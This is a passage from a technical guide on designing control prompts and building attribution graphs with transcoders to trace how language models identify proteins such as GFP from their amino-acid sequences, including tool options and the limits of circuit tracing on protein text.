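A model might pass this control and name GFP from its letters, yet still fail to get from the letters to the organism. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) offers a hypothesis for such failures. During training, the model learns to produce a name as the output of one fact and, separately, to use the name as the input to another, so the internal form it produces as an output may not work as an input. Such a model could write "GFP" when asked, but couldn't use the name to look up the jellyfish without writing it first.

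Shuffling a protein's sequence destroys the order of its amino acids but keeps the amount of each, which still carries some information. Mungall and Joachimiak gave 60 shuffled proteins to each of their models, and the three strongest still predicted a transmembrane helix, a segment that crosses a cell membrane, in 12 to 15 of them. These predictions need not be errors, since a shuffled chain can contain a water-repelling stretch by chance. The older Claude Opus 4.6, at high effort, assigned a known protein domain to 28 of the 60. A test therefore needs more than one shuffled copy and a function that composition alone doesn't suggest. Reversing the sequence is a stricter control because it keeps neighbouring residues together. Claude Fable 5.2 predicted the next residue about as badly in reversed proteins as in shuffled ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better on reversed proteins than on shuffled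 ones but worse than on real ones.

Removing the start of a sequence, such as GFP's first 30 residues, tests whether the model's answer depends on that famous opening. The model may also need the opening to name the protein, so the researcher should ask for the name again after the cut. If the model can no longer name the protein but still gives its function correctly, it probably didn't get the function from the name.

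Changing one residue tests whether the model takes account of the amino acid at an important position. In GFP, changing the glycine at position 67 to alanine should prevent the light-emitting part from forming. The same change at position 232, in the loose tail of the chain, should have little effect. A model that only recognises GFP and recalls its function will answer "fluorescence" for both variants. A model that labels only the position 67 variant non-fluorescent has used the residues as well as recognising the protein, as Mungall and Joachimiak's models appeared to do with enzymes.

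In their study, they kept harmless substitutions more than three residues away from any annotated site. When they changed a glutamate at position 318 of one enzyme, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 named the adjacent glutamate, at 317, as the catalytic residue and called the enzyme active. It is therefore better to choose a position whose neighbours are different amino acids, such as glycine 67. UniProt's annotation also needs checking, especially where curators inferred it from a similar protein. For the enzyme YrfG, UniProt lists the catalytic aspartate at position 9, but an alignment with better-studied relatives strongly suggests that it is at position 16.

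DsRed is the homologue control, and asking the question without a sequence measures the base rate. If the model gives the same answer without a sequence as it does with GFP's, there is no route from sequence to answer to trace.

### How tokenisers cut the letters

Many tokenisers start from single characters and join them into longer chunks, following a list of merges learned from a large sample of text. That sample is mostly prose and code, so the chunks have no biological meaning. The three residues that make GFP glow might share a chunk or be split between two. Chunks of two or more letters are common. Nearly all of Mungall and Joachimiak's next-residue questions to Gemini 4 Neon averaged at least two characters per token, although this count includes the English instructions.

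Inserting a single letter can change how a tokeniser cuts a sequence, so a model can receive different tokens for two nearly identical proteins. Enhanced GFP, a laboratory version that many papers print, has an extra V after the first M. If a tokeniser cuts MSKGEELFTG into "MS", "KG", "EEL" and "FTG", it might cut MVSKGEELFTG into "MV", "SK", "GE", "ELF" and "TG", leaving no chunk in common. The cuts often line up again further along, but a change near the start can alter chunks through much of the string.

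The researcher should therefore run every control through the tokeniser before giving it to the model. A substitution should change one chunk and leave the other chunk boundaries in place. The start of the sequence is best removed at a boundary, so that the remaining chunks stay the same. Shuffling letters changes the chunks as well as their order, so a second version should shuffle whole chunks. If the model still answers "fluorescence" to that version, it is relying on familiar fragments and not on their order.

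Putting a space between residues usually gives each one its own token, which makes the changes easy to compare. But papers and databases rarely print sequences that way, and a model that recognises a protein from the unbroken string may not recognise it from the spaced one. The recognition test therefore has to use the same format as the tracing.

### The question and the answer

The question should come after the sequence, so that everything the model computes while reading the letters is identical for the function question and the organism question. The researcher can then look for a single representation of GFP that serves both. If the question came first, the model could process the letters differently depending on what it had to answer. *Hopping Too Late* examines the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity and the last token of the whole prompt. The corresponding positions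 here are the last chunk of the sequence, where the model has received all the letters, and the word just before the answer.

An attribution graph explains the score of one token at a time, so a prompt's answer should ideally be a single token. "*Aequorea*" is a poor choice because a tokeniser will probably split it, and its first piece may begin many other words. "Jellyfish" is better, and even if the tokeniser splits it, the first piece is enough as long as no rival answer starts with it.

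The answer shouldn't be part of the protein's name. If a prompt asks for the colour of GFP's light, the answer is "green", which is also the first word of "green fluorescent protein". A feature for "green" could then represent the name or the colour, and the graph would be hard to read. This makes colour a poor choice, even though "green" and "red" are single tokens and would separate GFP from DsRed.

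A protein's name often takes several tokens. The probability of "green fluorescent protein" is the probability of "green" times the probability of "fluorescent" after "green", and so on through the last token. The protein's total score is the sum of the probabilities of all accepted forms of its name, including "GFP".

To stop the model writing the name before the property, the researcher should end the prompt where the property comes next and use only the next-token scores. A prompt that ends with "This protein is a" makes the name a likely continuation. In a chat model, the researcher also has to turn off written reasoning. Any examples that show the answer format should use unrelated proteins, leave out their names and not include animals that appear in the test.

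Researchers must also know exactly what text the model receives. When Mungall and Joachimiak sent a single sentence through Claude's command-line tool, the model received 5,851 tokens, and still received 573 under stricter settings. With an open-weight model, researchers can supply the tokens directly and avoid this added text.

### A worked set

The set below has eight beginnings. Each is run once with the ending "The function of this protein is" and once with "The animal that makes this protein is the". A further run prompts for the name. The table lists the expected function first, then the animal. "Guess" means whatever the model tends to answer without useful information. For the direct route, we assume that the model has linked GFP's opening letters to both answers.

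| Text before the question | Name route | Family route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP, all 238 letters | Fluorescence; jellyfish | Fluorescence; jellyfish by default | Fluorescence; jellyfish |
| The words "green fluorescent protein" | Fluorescence; jellyfish | Same | Same |
| GFP's letters, shuffled | Guess; guess | Same | Same |
| GFP without its first 30 residues | Fluorescence; jellyfish, if the model still recognises GFP | Fluorescence; jellyfish by default | Guess; guess |
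| GFP with glycine 67 changed to alanine | Fluorescence; jellyfish | Same | Same |
| DsRed | Fluorescence; coral | Fluorescence; jellyfish by default | Fluorescence; coral, if the model has memorised DsRed too |
| Ubiquitin, 76 letters | Marking proteins for breakdown; guess | Same | Same, if the model has memorised ubiquitin |
| No sequence | Guess; guess | Same | Same |

The prompts with the name, the shuffled letters, ubiquitin and no sequence show whether the model knows the facts and how it guesses, but they don't separate the routes.

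DsRed separates the name route from the family route if the model can name DsRed. Removing the start of GFP's sequence can expose a direct route that relies on it. But if the model has memorised both fluorescent proteins thoroughly, no prompt in the set separates the name route from the direct route, since both routes give "jellyfish" for GFP and "coral" for DsRed.

A model's naming mistakes can help separate the routes, because a wrong name should lead to wrong properties on the name route. If a model misidentifies DsRed as GFP but gives coral as its source, the animal probably didn't come from the name. If it answers "jellyfish", that may have come from the name, although the family default would also be jellyfish. The most informative prompts to trace are therefore the GFP and DsRed sequences with the animal question, in a model that names both correctly. If the model uses the name route,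 the two graphs should contain different identities leading to different animals.

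## Building an attribution graph for a protein prompt

Suppose a model can identify GFP from its amino-acid sequence and completes "The animal that makes this protein is the" with "jellyfish". The nodes of its attribution graph would be the prompt's tokens, the features active inside the model and the likeliest next words, connected by weighted arrows. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced the version of the method that the public tools use, extending the one in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda). The paper applied it to an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, using prompts about acronyms, sums and famous people. Building a graph for the GFP prompt would take the same steps, but a long protein sequence makes most of them harder.

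### Replacing the MLPs with transcoders

The MLPs are the main obstacle to building an attribution graph. An MLP combines its inputs non-linearly, so it is hard to divide its output among them, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute, called a transcoder, to give the same output for the same input using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

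Take one token position, and let x_ℓ be the vector that the MLP in layer ℓ receives and y_ℓ its output. The transcoder first computes how active each feature is:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

Each row of the matrix E_ℓ, the encoder, belongs to one feature and gives the direction to which that feature responds. JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds the feature's threshold and turns anything lower into zero. A second matrix, the decoder, turns the active features into an estimate of the MLP's output. In a per-layer transcoder, the estimate uses only features from the same layer:

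ŷ_ℓ = D_ℓ a_ℓ

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one, so the estimate adds up contributions from all layers so far:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Training adjusts the matrices to make this total as small as possible:

loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i)

The first sum is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second sum penalises activity over all features, where d_i is everything that feature i writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty mainly limits how many features are active at once. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to reconstruction accuracy, and c sets how soon the penalty levels off.

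The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active features per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped the penalty and kept only the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model. Their transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained.

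The replacement model is the original model with transcoders in place of its MLPs. An error in one layer becomes part of the next layer's input, so errors accumulate. In the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer.

### Making one prompt's computation linear

Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model, which is valid for one prompt only. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's estimate at each layer and token position, and add that difference back as a constant. Each constant is an error node in the graph. It has arrows going out but none coming in, because nothing in the transcoder explains it.

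They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt. An attention pattern is the set of weights an attention head uses to mix in information from earlier positions, and a normalisation factor is the number the model divides a vector by to control its size. Both depend on the activations, so if they could vary, the combined effect of several features would no longer be the sum of their separate contributions.

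The local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the input in question, because the error terms are specific to that input. The match is also guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Even if the transcoder captured nothing about proteins, the local replacement model would still output "jellyfish", because the error nodes would supply whatever the transcoder missed.

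### Computing the edges

With everything else fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a product of two numbers:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the source feature, and w(s→t) is how much one unit of that activation adds to the input of the target feature. For a cross-layer transcoder,

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) e_t

where ℓ runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The vector d_s(ℓ) is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction to which the target responds. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes how information travels from one place to the other. It is itself a sum over all possible routes through the residual stream and the attention heads. At each layer, information either stays at its position unchanged or moves to a later position through a head, which multiplies it by the fixed attention weight and by the head's own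 output matrix.

Suppose a feature for GFP's opening letters has an activation of 4, and each unit of activation adds 0.3 to the input of a "GFP" feature at the end of the sequence. The edge from the first feature to the second then has a weight of 1.2. All the edges into the "GFP" feature add up to its total input, so if that total is 3, the feature for the opening letters supplied 40% of it. The software computes all the edges into a node with a single backward pass, which runs from that node back to the prompt, and repeats this for each node.

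Edges show only direct effects. To include effects that pass through other features, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum, so that they add up to 1. If  is the resulting matrix, Â² contains the strengths of all two-step paths, Â³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. The sum over paths of every length is

B = Â + Â² + Â³ + … = (I − Â)⁻¹ − I

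where I is the identity matrix. An entry of B is the total influence of one node on another. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so a feature that made "jellyfish" less likely can have as much influence as one that made it more likely. The signed edges have to settle which it was.

### Scoring and pruning the graph

Two scores measure how much of the computation the graph attributes to features rather than error nodes. Every path to the answer starts at either a token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that starts at tokens:

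replacement = Σ_e B(answer, e), summed over the prompt's tokens e

The completeness score gives partial credit. For each node v, let f_v be the share of its direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the answer:

completeness = Σ_v B(answer, v) f_v / Σ_v B(answer, v)

The answer itself counts with a weight of 1.

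A simple graph might have one token, one error node, a "GFP" feature and the answer. The answer gets 70% of its input from the feature, 20% from the token and 10% from the error node. The feature gets 60% from the token and 40% from the error node. The token's total influence on the answer is 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62, which is also the replacement score. The completeness score is (0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) / 1.7, or about 0.78.

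Long chains of steps lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. If every node gets 90% of its input from tokens and features, only about 66% of the influence is free of errors after four steps and 59% after five. Zhuo and colleagues measured averages of 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement on 100 ordinary prompts. If a model needs many steps to identify a protein from its amino-acid letters, the graph will tend to have a low replacement score even if each step is well explained.

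A raw graph can have millions of edges, so the last step is to prune it. The standard procedure ranks the nodes by their influence on the answer and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then does the same for edges, with a threshold of 98%. For an acronym prompt, this left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, counting the removed nodes as errors. Raising the node threshold to 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

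The default pruning limit is risky for proteins. If a model recognises GFP from many weak clues along the whole chain, each clue has little influence, and pruning deletes many of them. The graph may then suggest that the model relied on a few well-known amino acids. Before pruning, a researcher should add up the influence of each stretch of the sequence to see how widely the evidence is spread.

Even a complete graph leaves out inactive features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for known people suppress "can't answer" features, which then don't appear in the graph. A model might likewise have features for a default response to unfamiliar sequences, which GFP's sequence suppresses. Comparing the GFP graph with the graph for a shuffled copy of the sequence can reveal these features, because they should be active for the shuffled copy.

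Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs against the original model. On 20 prompts, they switched off features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence given by the graph. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, the responses were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. A graph therefore provides hypotheses to test, and its long chains are the least reliable part.

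### Cross-layer or per-layer transcoders

Many features in neighbouring layers represent the same thing. A graph from per-layer transcoders shows each of them separately, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent them all with one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph replaced with features in the first layer. In one pair of graphs, the average path from prompt to answer was 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. On a prompt about patent examiners, the cross-layer transcoder raised the replacement score from 0.37 to 0.61 and barely changed completeness.

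Cross-layer transcoders need more parameters per feature, because each feature has separate output weights for every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that they still do at least as well as per-layer transcoders for the same training compute, since they need fewer features. But they may merge steps that the original model takes separately, which is a drawback here. Where both kinds exist for a model, it makes sense to build a graph with each.

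Neither kind of transcoder works equally well at every depth. When Zhuo and colleagues gave each layer of Qwen3-8B-Base the same number of active features, over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 remained unexplained, compared with less than 4% in the last layer. Letting the number of active features vary between layers reduced the unexplained variance in those middle layers by less than two percentage points. Ameisen and colleagues find that more abstract features are common in the middle layers, so an identity step may well occur where the transcoders are weakest.

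### Tools and models

The main public tool is *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free library that Anthropic released in May 2025. It computes the graph, displays it for labelling and can change features to test an explanation. By default, it traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer make up 95% of the probability. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, runs it in a browser for two small models. Running it locally requires a GPU and about 15 GB of memory for the smallest models, and up to 40 GB for larger ones.

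The table gives open models with trained transcoders. Most of the entries come from PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, as it stood in May 2026.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | Yes | Yes, with 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Yes | For the 8B base model, from Zhuo and colleagues |
| Gemma-3, 270M to 27B | Yes | None listed |
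| GPT-OSS 20B | None listed | Yes |

OLMo-2 7B also has a cross-layer transcoder, which Eidt and Feldhus trained for a web application aimed at non-specialists (*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, 2026). *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides an open library for training new transcoders of this kind.

The table does not include Qwen 3.8, the best open-weight model in Tu's test, so it makes sense to first run the recognition test on the largest models it does include and trace any that pass. If none pass, a researcher could fine-tune one of them on proteins and keep the existing transcoders. The library's examples include a similar shortcut, which uses transcoders trained on the base Gemma-2 2B for the instruction-tuned version. But fine-tuning would change how the model handles amino-acid sequences more than anything else, and the old transcoders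 would not capture those changes, so they would end up in the error nodes.

Tracing the Dallas question first is a good way to check the setup. Hanna and colleagues found a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin" in Gemma-2 2B, so even a small open model can give a readable graph of a two-step answer.

### A prompt with over a hundred tokens

At two letters per token, GFP's sequence takes about 120 tokens. With 360 active features per token, as in the transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, the graph would have about 43,000 feature nodes and over 4,000 error nodes, and the matrix would have more than two billion entries. Hanna and colleagues warn that long prompts slow the calculation and can make the matrix too large to handle. By default, their tool stops at 7,500 feature nodes.

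One solution is to build only the important part of the graph. The software starts from the answer, finds the nodes with the most influence, traces those back, updates the ranking, and repeats until it reaches a set number of nodes. This works well if a few features dominate. If the evidence is spread thinly over the sequence, the software may stop before it gets back to the amino-acid letters.

A better choice of target also helps. Many features in the GFP graph will raise the score of every animal name because the answer should be an animal. Tracing the score of "jellyfish" minus that of "coral", which circuit-tracer allows, largely removes these features and leaves those that favoured one animal over the other. The tool can also trace back from a direction inside the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does this with a probe, a simple detector that researchers train to recognise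 a concept in a model's activations. With a probe for GFP at the last token of the sequence, one could trace how the model gets from the letters to the protein's identity, and leave the question about the animal for a second, smaller graph. The probe's graph would show where the signal for GFP comes from, but not whether the model uses it to answer.

The simplest way to stay below the tool's limit is to use a shorter sequence. GFP's first 30 residues take about 15 tokens, or 5,400 feature nodes. The model has to pass the recognition test again with this fragment, and the graph will explain only how it recognises the fragment, which is GFP's famous opening. Human insulin is a good alternative for the question about function, since the complete hormone is short enough to use whole.

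### Text that transcoders have rarely met

A transcoder can reconstruct only the kinds of model activity that were common when it was trained. Zhuo and colleagues trained theirs on a mixture of general text, written reasoning and instructions, while Draye and colleagues used web pages. Strings of amino-acid letters must be rare in both datasets.

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in which some words were scrambled and irregularly capitalised, and the model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace where the refusal came from. For a tokeniser, a protein sequence is similar text, and it is far longer. The graph will probably be clear for the question, where "animal" leads to "say an animal", but full of error nodes for the sequence.

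A larger transcoder trained on the same text would help only a little. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of features reduced the unexplained variance by about 11%, so a transcoder that left 60% unexplained on protein text might still leave 53%. Continuing to train the transcoder on text that contains sequences is more promising. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) took a similar approach, training transcoders for Gemma-3 4B on a specially chosen dataset before tracing how the model handles images. ProtoMech, the method for tracing ESM-2, shows that cross-layer transcoders can fit protein data, at least in a model that processes only proteins.

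Training a cross-layer transcoder for a small model takes a moderate amount of computing time. Draye and colleagues trained one from scratch for Llama-3.2 1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using eight H100 GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 GPU-hours for Gemma-2 2B and 3,844 for Gemma-2 9B. Storage can be a bigger problem than computing time. Saving the activations for the Llama run took about 20 terabytes before compression and 4 after.

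The transcoder's training text should mix sequences with ordinary prose, or the transcoder may get worse at reconstructing the MLP's output on the prompt's question. It should also leave out the proteins the researcher intends to trace. A transcoder trained on thousands of copies of GFP could form a dedicated GFP feature because that reconstructs them efficiently, even if the model reaches the same output through several unrelated clues. More generally, a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output perfectly on its training text and still compute it differently. Extra training can reduce the error nodes, but the features that replace them may not be ones the model uses.

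Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations, and nearly all of these tokens were the first in a text. Their transcoder therefore never learned to reconstruct that position. If a prompt starts with M, the first letter of GFP's sequence, the error node there may be very large. Starting the prompt with a few ordinary words, such as "Here is a protein sequence:", avoids this problem by moving the sequence away from the first position.

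### Recognition that depends on attention

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why the model moved it. Sometimes this leaves out the whole explanation. A model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph has an arrow from the first "Sally" to the predicted one but nothing about "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, without showing how the model determined that 1945 was correct.

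The same could happen with protein recognition. To detect MSKGEELFTG, a model has to combine several neighbouring tokens. If its heads always attend one or two tokens back, regardless of the text, the graph loses nothing when their attention patterns are fixed, because its arrows still show which fragments were combined. But a head at the end of the sequence might attend to whichever stretch is most distinctive. Selecting that stretch would then be part of recognising the protein, and the graph would not explain how it was selected.

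A researcher can test whether it matters where the model attends by running it on GFP with attention patterns recorded on a copy of the sequence whose tokens have been reordered. If "jellyfish" remains the top prediction, where the model attends probably mattered little. If it disappears, the original patterns may have helped the model recognize the protein, although the substituted patterns could also have disrupted the model in unrelated ways. Running the same test on an English passage of similar length shows how much disruption to expect.

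Methods for explaining attention patterns exist, but they add a lot of work. An attention score depends on both the position that receives information and the position that supplies it, so one can divide the score among pairs of features, one from each position. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. If 200 features are active at each position, there are 40,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens. Hanna and colleagues mention work by Kamath and colleagues that adds this kind of attribution to the graphs, while Draye and colleagues list it as future work for their library.

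Another approach is to retrain the model so that its heads attend to fewer tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did this with GPT-2, a small, early language model. To account for 90% of the effect along an edge, the sparse version needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours. However, the graph then describes the retrained model, which may recognise proteins differently or no longer recognise them, so that model would have to pass the recognition test again.

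### Tracing without a replacement model

If the transcoders fail on protein text, there are methods that don't need them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, which traces why each attention head attends to the tokens it does. ACC++ uses a single forward pass through the original model, so it has no reconstruction errors.

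For a head that passes information from token s to token d, the attention score before the final scaling is

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions and Ω is a matrix that belongs to the head. A standard operation, singular value decomposition, splits Ω into pairs of directions, one to match against each vector. Each vector is in turn a sum of what earlier parts of the model wrote. ACC++ treats every combination of an earlier part and a direction as a candidate signal and estimates how much each one raised the attention that d pays to s. It then removes the strongest candidates one by one until that attention falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the causes, and the method repeats the procedure for the heads that produced them.

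The graphs are small, averaging 87 nodes and 215 edges for Gemma-2 2B on a task in which the model has to work out who receives an object. Many edges are hard to interpret, though. When Franco and colleagues had another language model describe each signal, only 31% of the descriptions for Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test, compared with 63% for GPT-2 Small.

For protein prompts, the greater limitation of ACC++ is that it can trace a signal that steers a head back to the MLP that wrote it, but not to what caused that MLP's output. On the Dallas question, Hanna and colleagues used transcoders to find Texas features in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues traced the same question in the same model and describe a head in layer 18 that attends to geographic associations at "Dallas" and moves "Austin" to the end of the prompt. They don't mention a Texas step. Both accounts can be true, since MLPs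 at "Dallas" may work out the state before the head reads from that position. If MLPs likewise turn the amino-acid letters into "GFP", ACC++ could miss the step that identifies the protein. ACC++ is best used alongside a transcoder graph, to explain the attention patterns.

The model's own neurons are another alternative to transcoder features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders and found that many of their features closely match a single neuron. In the later layers, such features account for over half of all feature activity in most of the models. The other features varied more between training runs and matched the MLP's actual computation less well. When they kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction, the resulting model matched the original's output more closely than one with transcoders.

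Neurons need no training on protein text, and a graph that includes all of them has no error nodes. But they seem poorly suited to the first stage of recognition, where the model assembles fragments of the sequence. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that respond to particular two-word phrases. The transcoder feature they selected responded to its phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. A fragment such as "MS" followed by "KG" is the same kind of pattern. A reasonable compromise is to use transcoders in the early layers and check the later part of the graph against neurons.

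### When to abandon a graph

Even on ordinary text, many graphs are uninformative. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about 25% of prompts in early 2025, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a third-party summary of their work. A research review published on Neuronpedia later that year still described the available tools as good enough to answer many important questions. Transcoders have since become easier to train, and Draye and colleagues report typical scores of about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on two small models. These scores, which also come from ordinary text, measure how much of the computation passes through features, not whether people can interpret those features, so they don't show that the share of informative graphs has risen.

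Nobody has set a standard for protein prompts, so the checks below are proposals. The first is to calculate completeness using only the nodes at sequence tokens, because the overall score can be high if the transcoders handle the English question well. On ordinary text, completeness is around 0.9. If completeness for the sequence is below 0.5, the features there get most of their input from error nodes, and the graph can't show how the letters led to anything. Between 0.5 and 0.8, individual paths may still be worth testing, but the absence of a "GFP" feature means little.

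A second check compares GFP with a shuffled copy. If the model answers "jellyfish" only for the real sequence, its activations must differ between the two prompts. If the features at the sequence tokens are nearly the same and only the error nodes differ, the transcoders have missed the difference that the graph was meant to explain. This can happen even with a completeness of 0.8, because features for "capital letters" or "scientific data" can account for much of the activity in any protein-like string.

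The researcher should also build the graph with a second set of transcoders, which is possible for Gemma-2 2B and a few other models. Features that appear with only one set may be products of how that set was trained. If a path from the letters through "GFP" to "jellyfish" appears in both graphs, it is a much better candidate for an intervention.

A graph that fails these checks can't be used to tell which route the model took. If completeness is the problem, it is worth training the transcoders further on sequences. If the attention test fails, ACC++ or a similar method is needed. If neither helps, one can still search without a transcoder for a direction that represents GFP and test it by a swap.

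## How letters become a recognised protein

The first half of the GFP graph would run from the sequence's tokens to the model's representation of the protein, if the model forms one. The circuits that researchers have traced in protein language models are the best available guide to what this half might contain.

A model could use four kinds of feature to get from the letters to a recognised protein. A chunk feature responds to a fixed run of letters, such as MSKGEELFTG at the start of GFP. A motif feature responds to a short pattern that many proteins share. Most kinases, for example, have the residues HRD where the reaction takes place. A family feature responds to members of one family, even those with few letters in common. A protein feature responds to a single protein, and only this kind could serve as an identity step.

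### Telling the features apart

To label a feature, researchers usually run the model on a large collection of sequences and look at the ones that activate the feature most. They can also change some of the letters and see whether the feature stays active.

| Feature | Examples that activate it most | Response to mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk | The same letters each time, in papers, patents and database entries | Any change inside the chunk switches it off, however similar the new amino acid; changes elsewhere do nothing |
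| Motif | Different proteins that share a few residues at a fixed spacing | Changes at the fixed positions switch it off; changes between them do little |
| Family | Many members of one family, with different letters | Single changes do little unless they hit an important motif; the feature weakens as changes accumulate |
| Protein | One protein, in all its published versions | Survives scattered changes, but is inactive on close relatives |

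A sequence logo makes the first method more exact. Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, took the 100 proteins that activated a feature most and lined them up at the residue where it was most active. They then gave each amino acid at each nearby position a height, in bits:

h = f · (log₂ 20 − H − e)

Here f is the share of the 100 sequences with that amino acid at that position. H is the entropy of the position, −Σ f log₂ f over all the amino acids found there, and e, about 0.14, corrects for the small sample. If all 100 sequences have the same amino acid at a position, its letter is about 4.2 bits high. A chunk feature should give tall letters at every position, while a motif feature should give a few tall letters with noise between them.

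Family features often have no clear logo, because they respond to proteins with different letters. For these, Nainani and colleagues used domains, the parts of proteins that fold as units and often define a family. They measured how often a protein with a given domain activated the feature more than a protein of similar length without it. For 17 of the 23 features they tested, this happened more than 95% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 18).

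Telling a feature for one protein from a feature for its family requires a collection of sequences that includes close relatives. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) takes at most one sequence from each large group of near-identical proteins, so that no group dominates. This suits most purposes, but in such a collection a feature that responds only to GFP would look the same as one that also responds to GFP's closest relatives. A collection used to look for an identity step should include those relatives, along with DsRed and other fluorescent proteins.

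Much of what researchers know about protein features comes from sparse autoencoders. These resemble transcoders, but they break down a single activation into features instead of imitating an MLP. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) describes 16,384 such features from one layer of a large protein language model, all of which GPT-5 labelled. They include 3,096 for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 2,254 for domains, but only 269 for short sequence motifs. The paper names eleven categories, which cover all but 271 of the features, and no category is for individual proteins. Features for individual proteins may be rare in such models, or the labelling may have had no category for them.

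Features for the same kind of protein can differ in how specific they are. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reviews a study of ESM-2 in which one feature responded to beta-barrels, a common barrel-shaped fold, and another responded to only one class of them. A third feature responded to the Nudix box, a motif found in certain enzymes. It was also strongly active on a protein that had no Nudix box listed in Swiss-Prot, but another database confirmed that the motif was there. A mismatch between a feature and an annotation may therefore be due to an error in the annotation.

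### Circuits for kinases and NADP-binding proteins

ProtoMech, the method in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, replaces the MLPs of the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers, with a cross-layer transcoder and keeps the original attention outputs. ESM-2 doesn't output protein families, so the researchers trained a probe for each family on the output of the last MLP, then tested it on the transcoder's version of that output. The average F1 score, which counts both missed members and false positives, fell from 0.92 to 0.82, so the transcoder kept 89% of the performance. The researchers also used probes to predict how well mutated versions of a protein work. The rank correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements fell from 0.50 to 0.41, which is 82% of the original.

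To find a circuit, the researchers ranked the features by their contribution to the probe's output and added them in small batches until performance was close enough to the original. The family circuits averaged 150 features, about 0.8% of the total, and kept 79% of the original performance. The circuits for mutated proteins averaged 167 features and kept 74%.

The kinase circuit starts with a layer 1 feature for arginine, the R in HRD. It feeds a layer 3 feature for the whole HRD motif. In layer 5, one feature responds to the site that binds ATP and another to the glycine-rich loop that holds ATP in place. The circuit for proteins that bind NADP⁺, an electron carrier, also starts with a single amino acid. A layer 1 feature for phenylalanine feeds a layer 4 feature for the Rossmann fold, a structure common in these proteins, and this feeds a layer 5 feature for the fold's binding pockets.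 In both circuits, the last layer returns to single amino acids, probably because ESM-2 has to output one.

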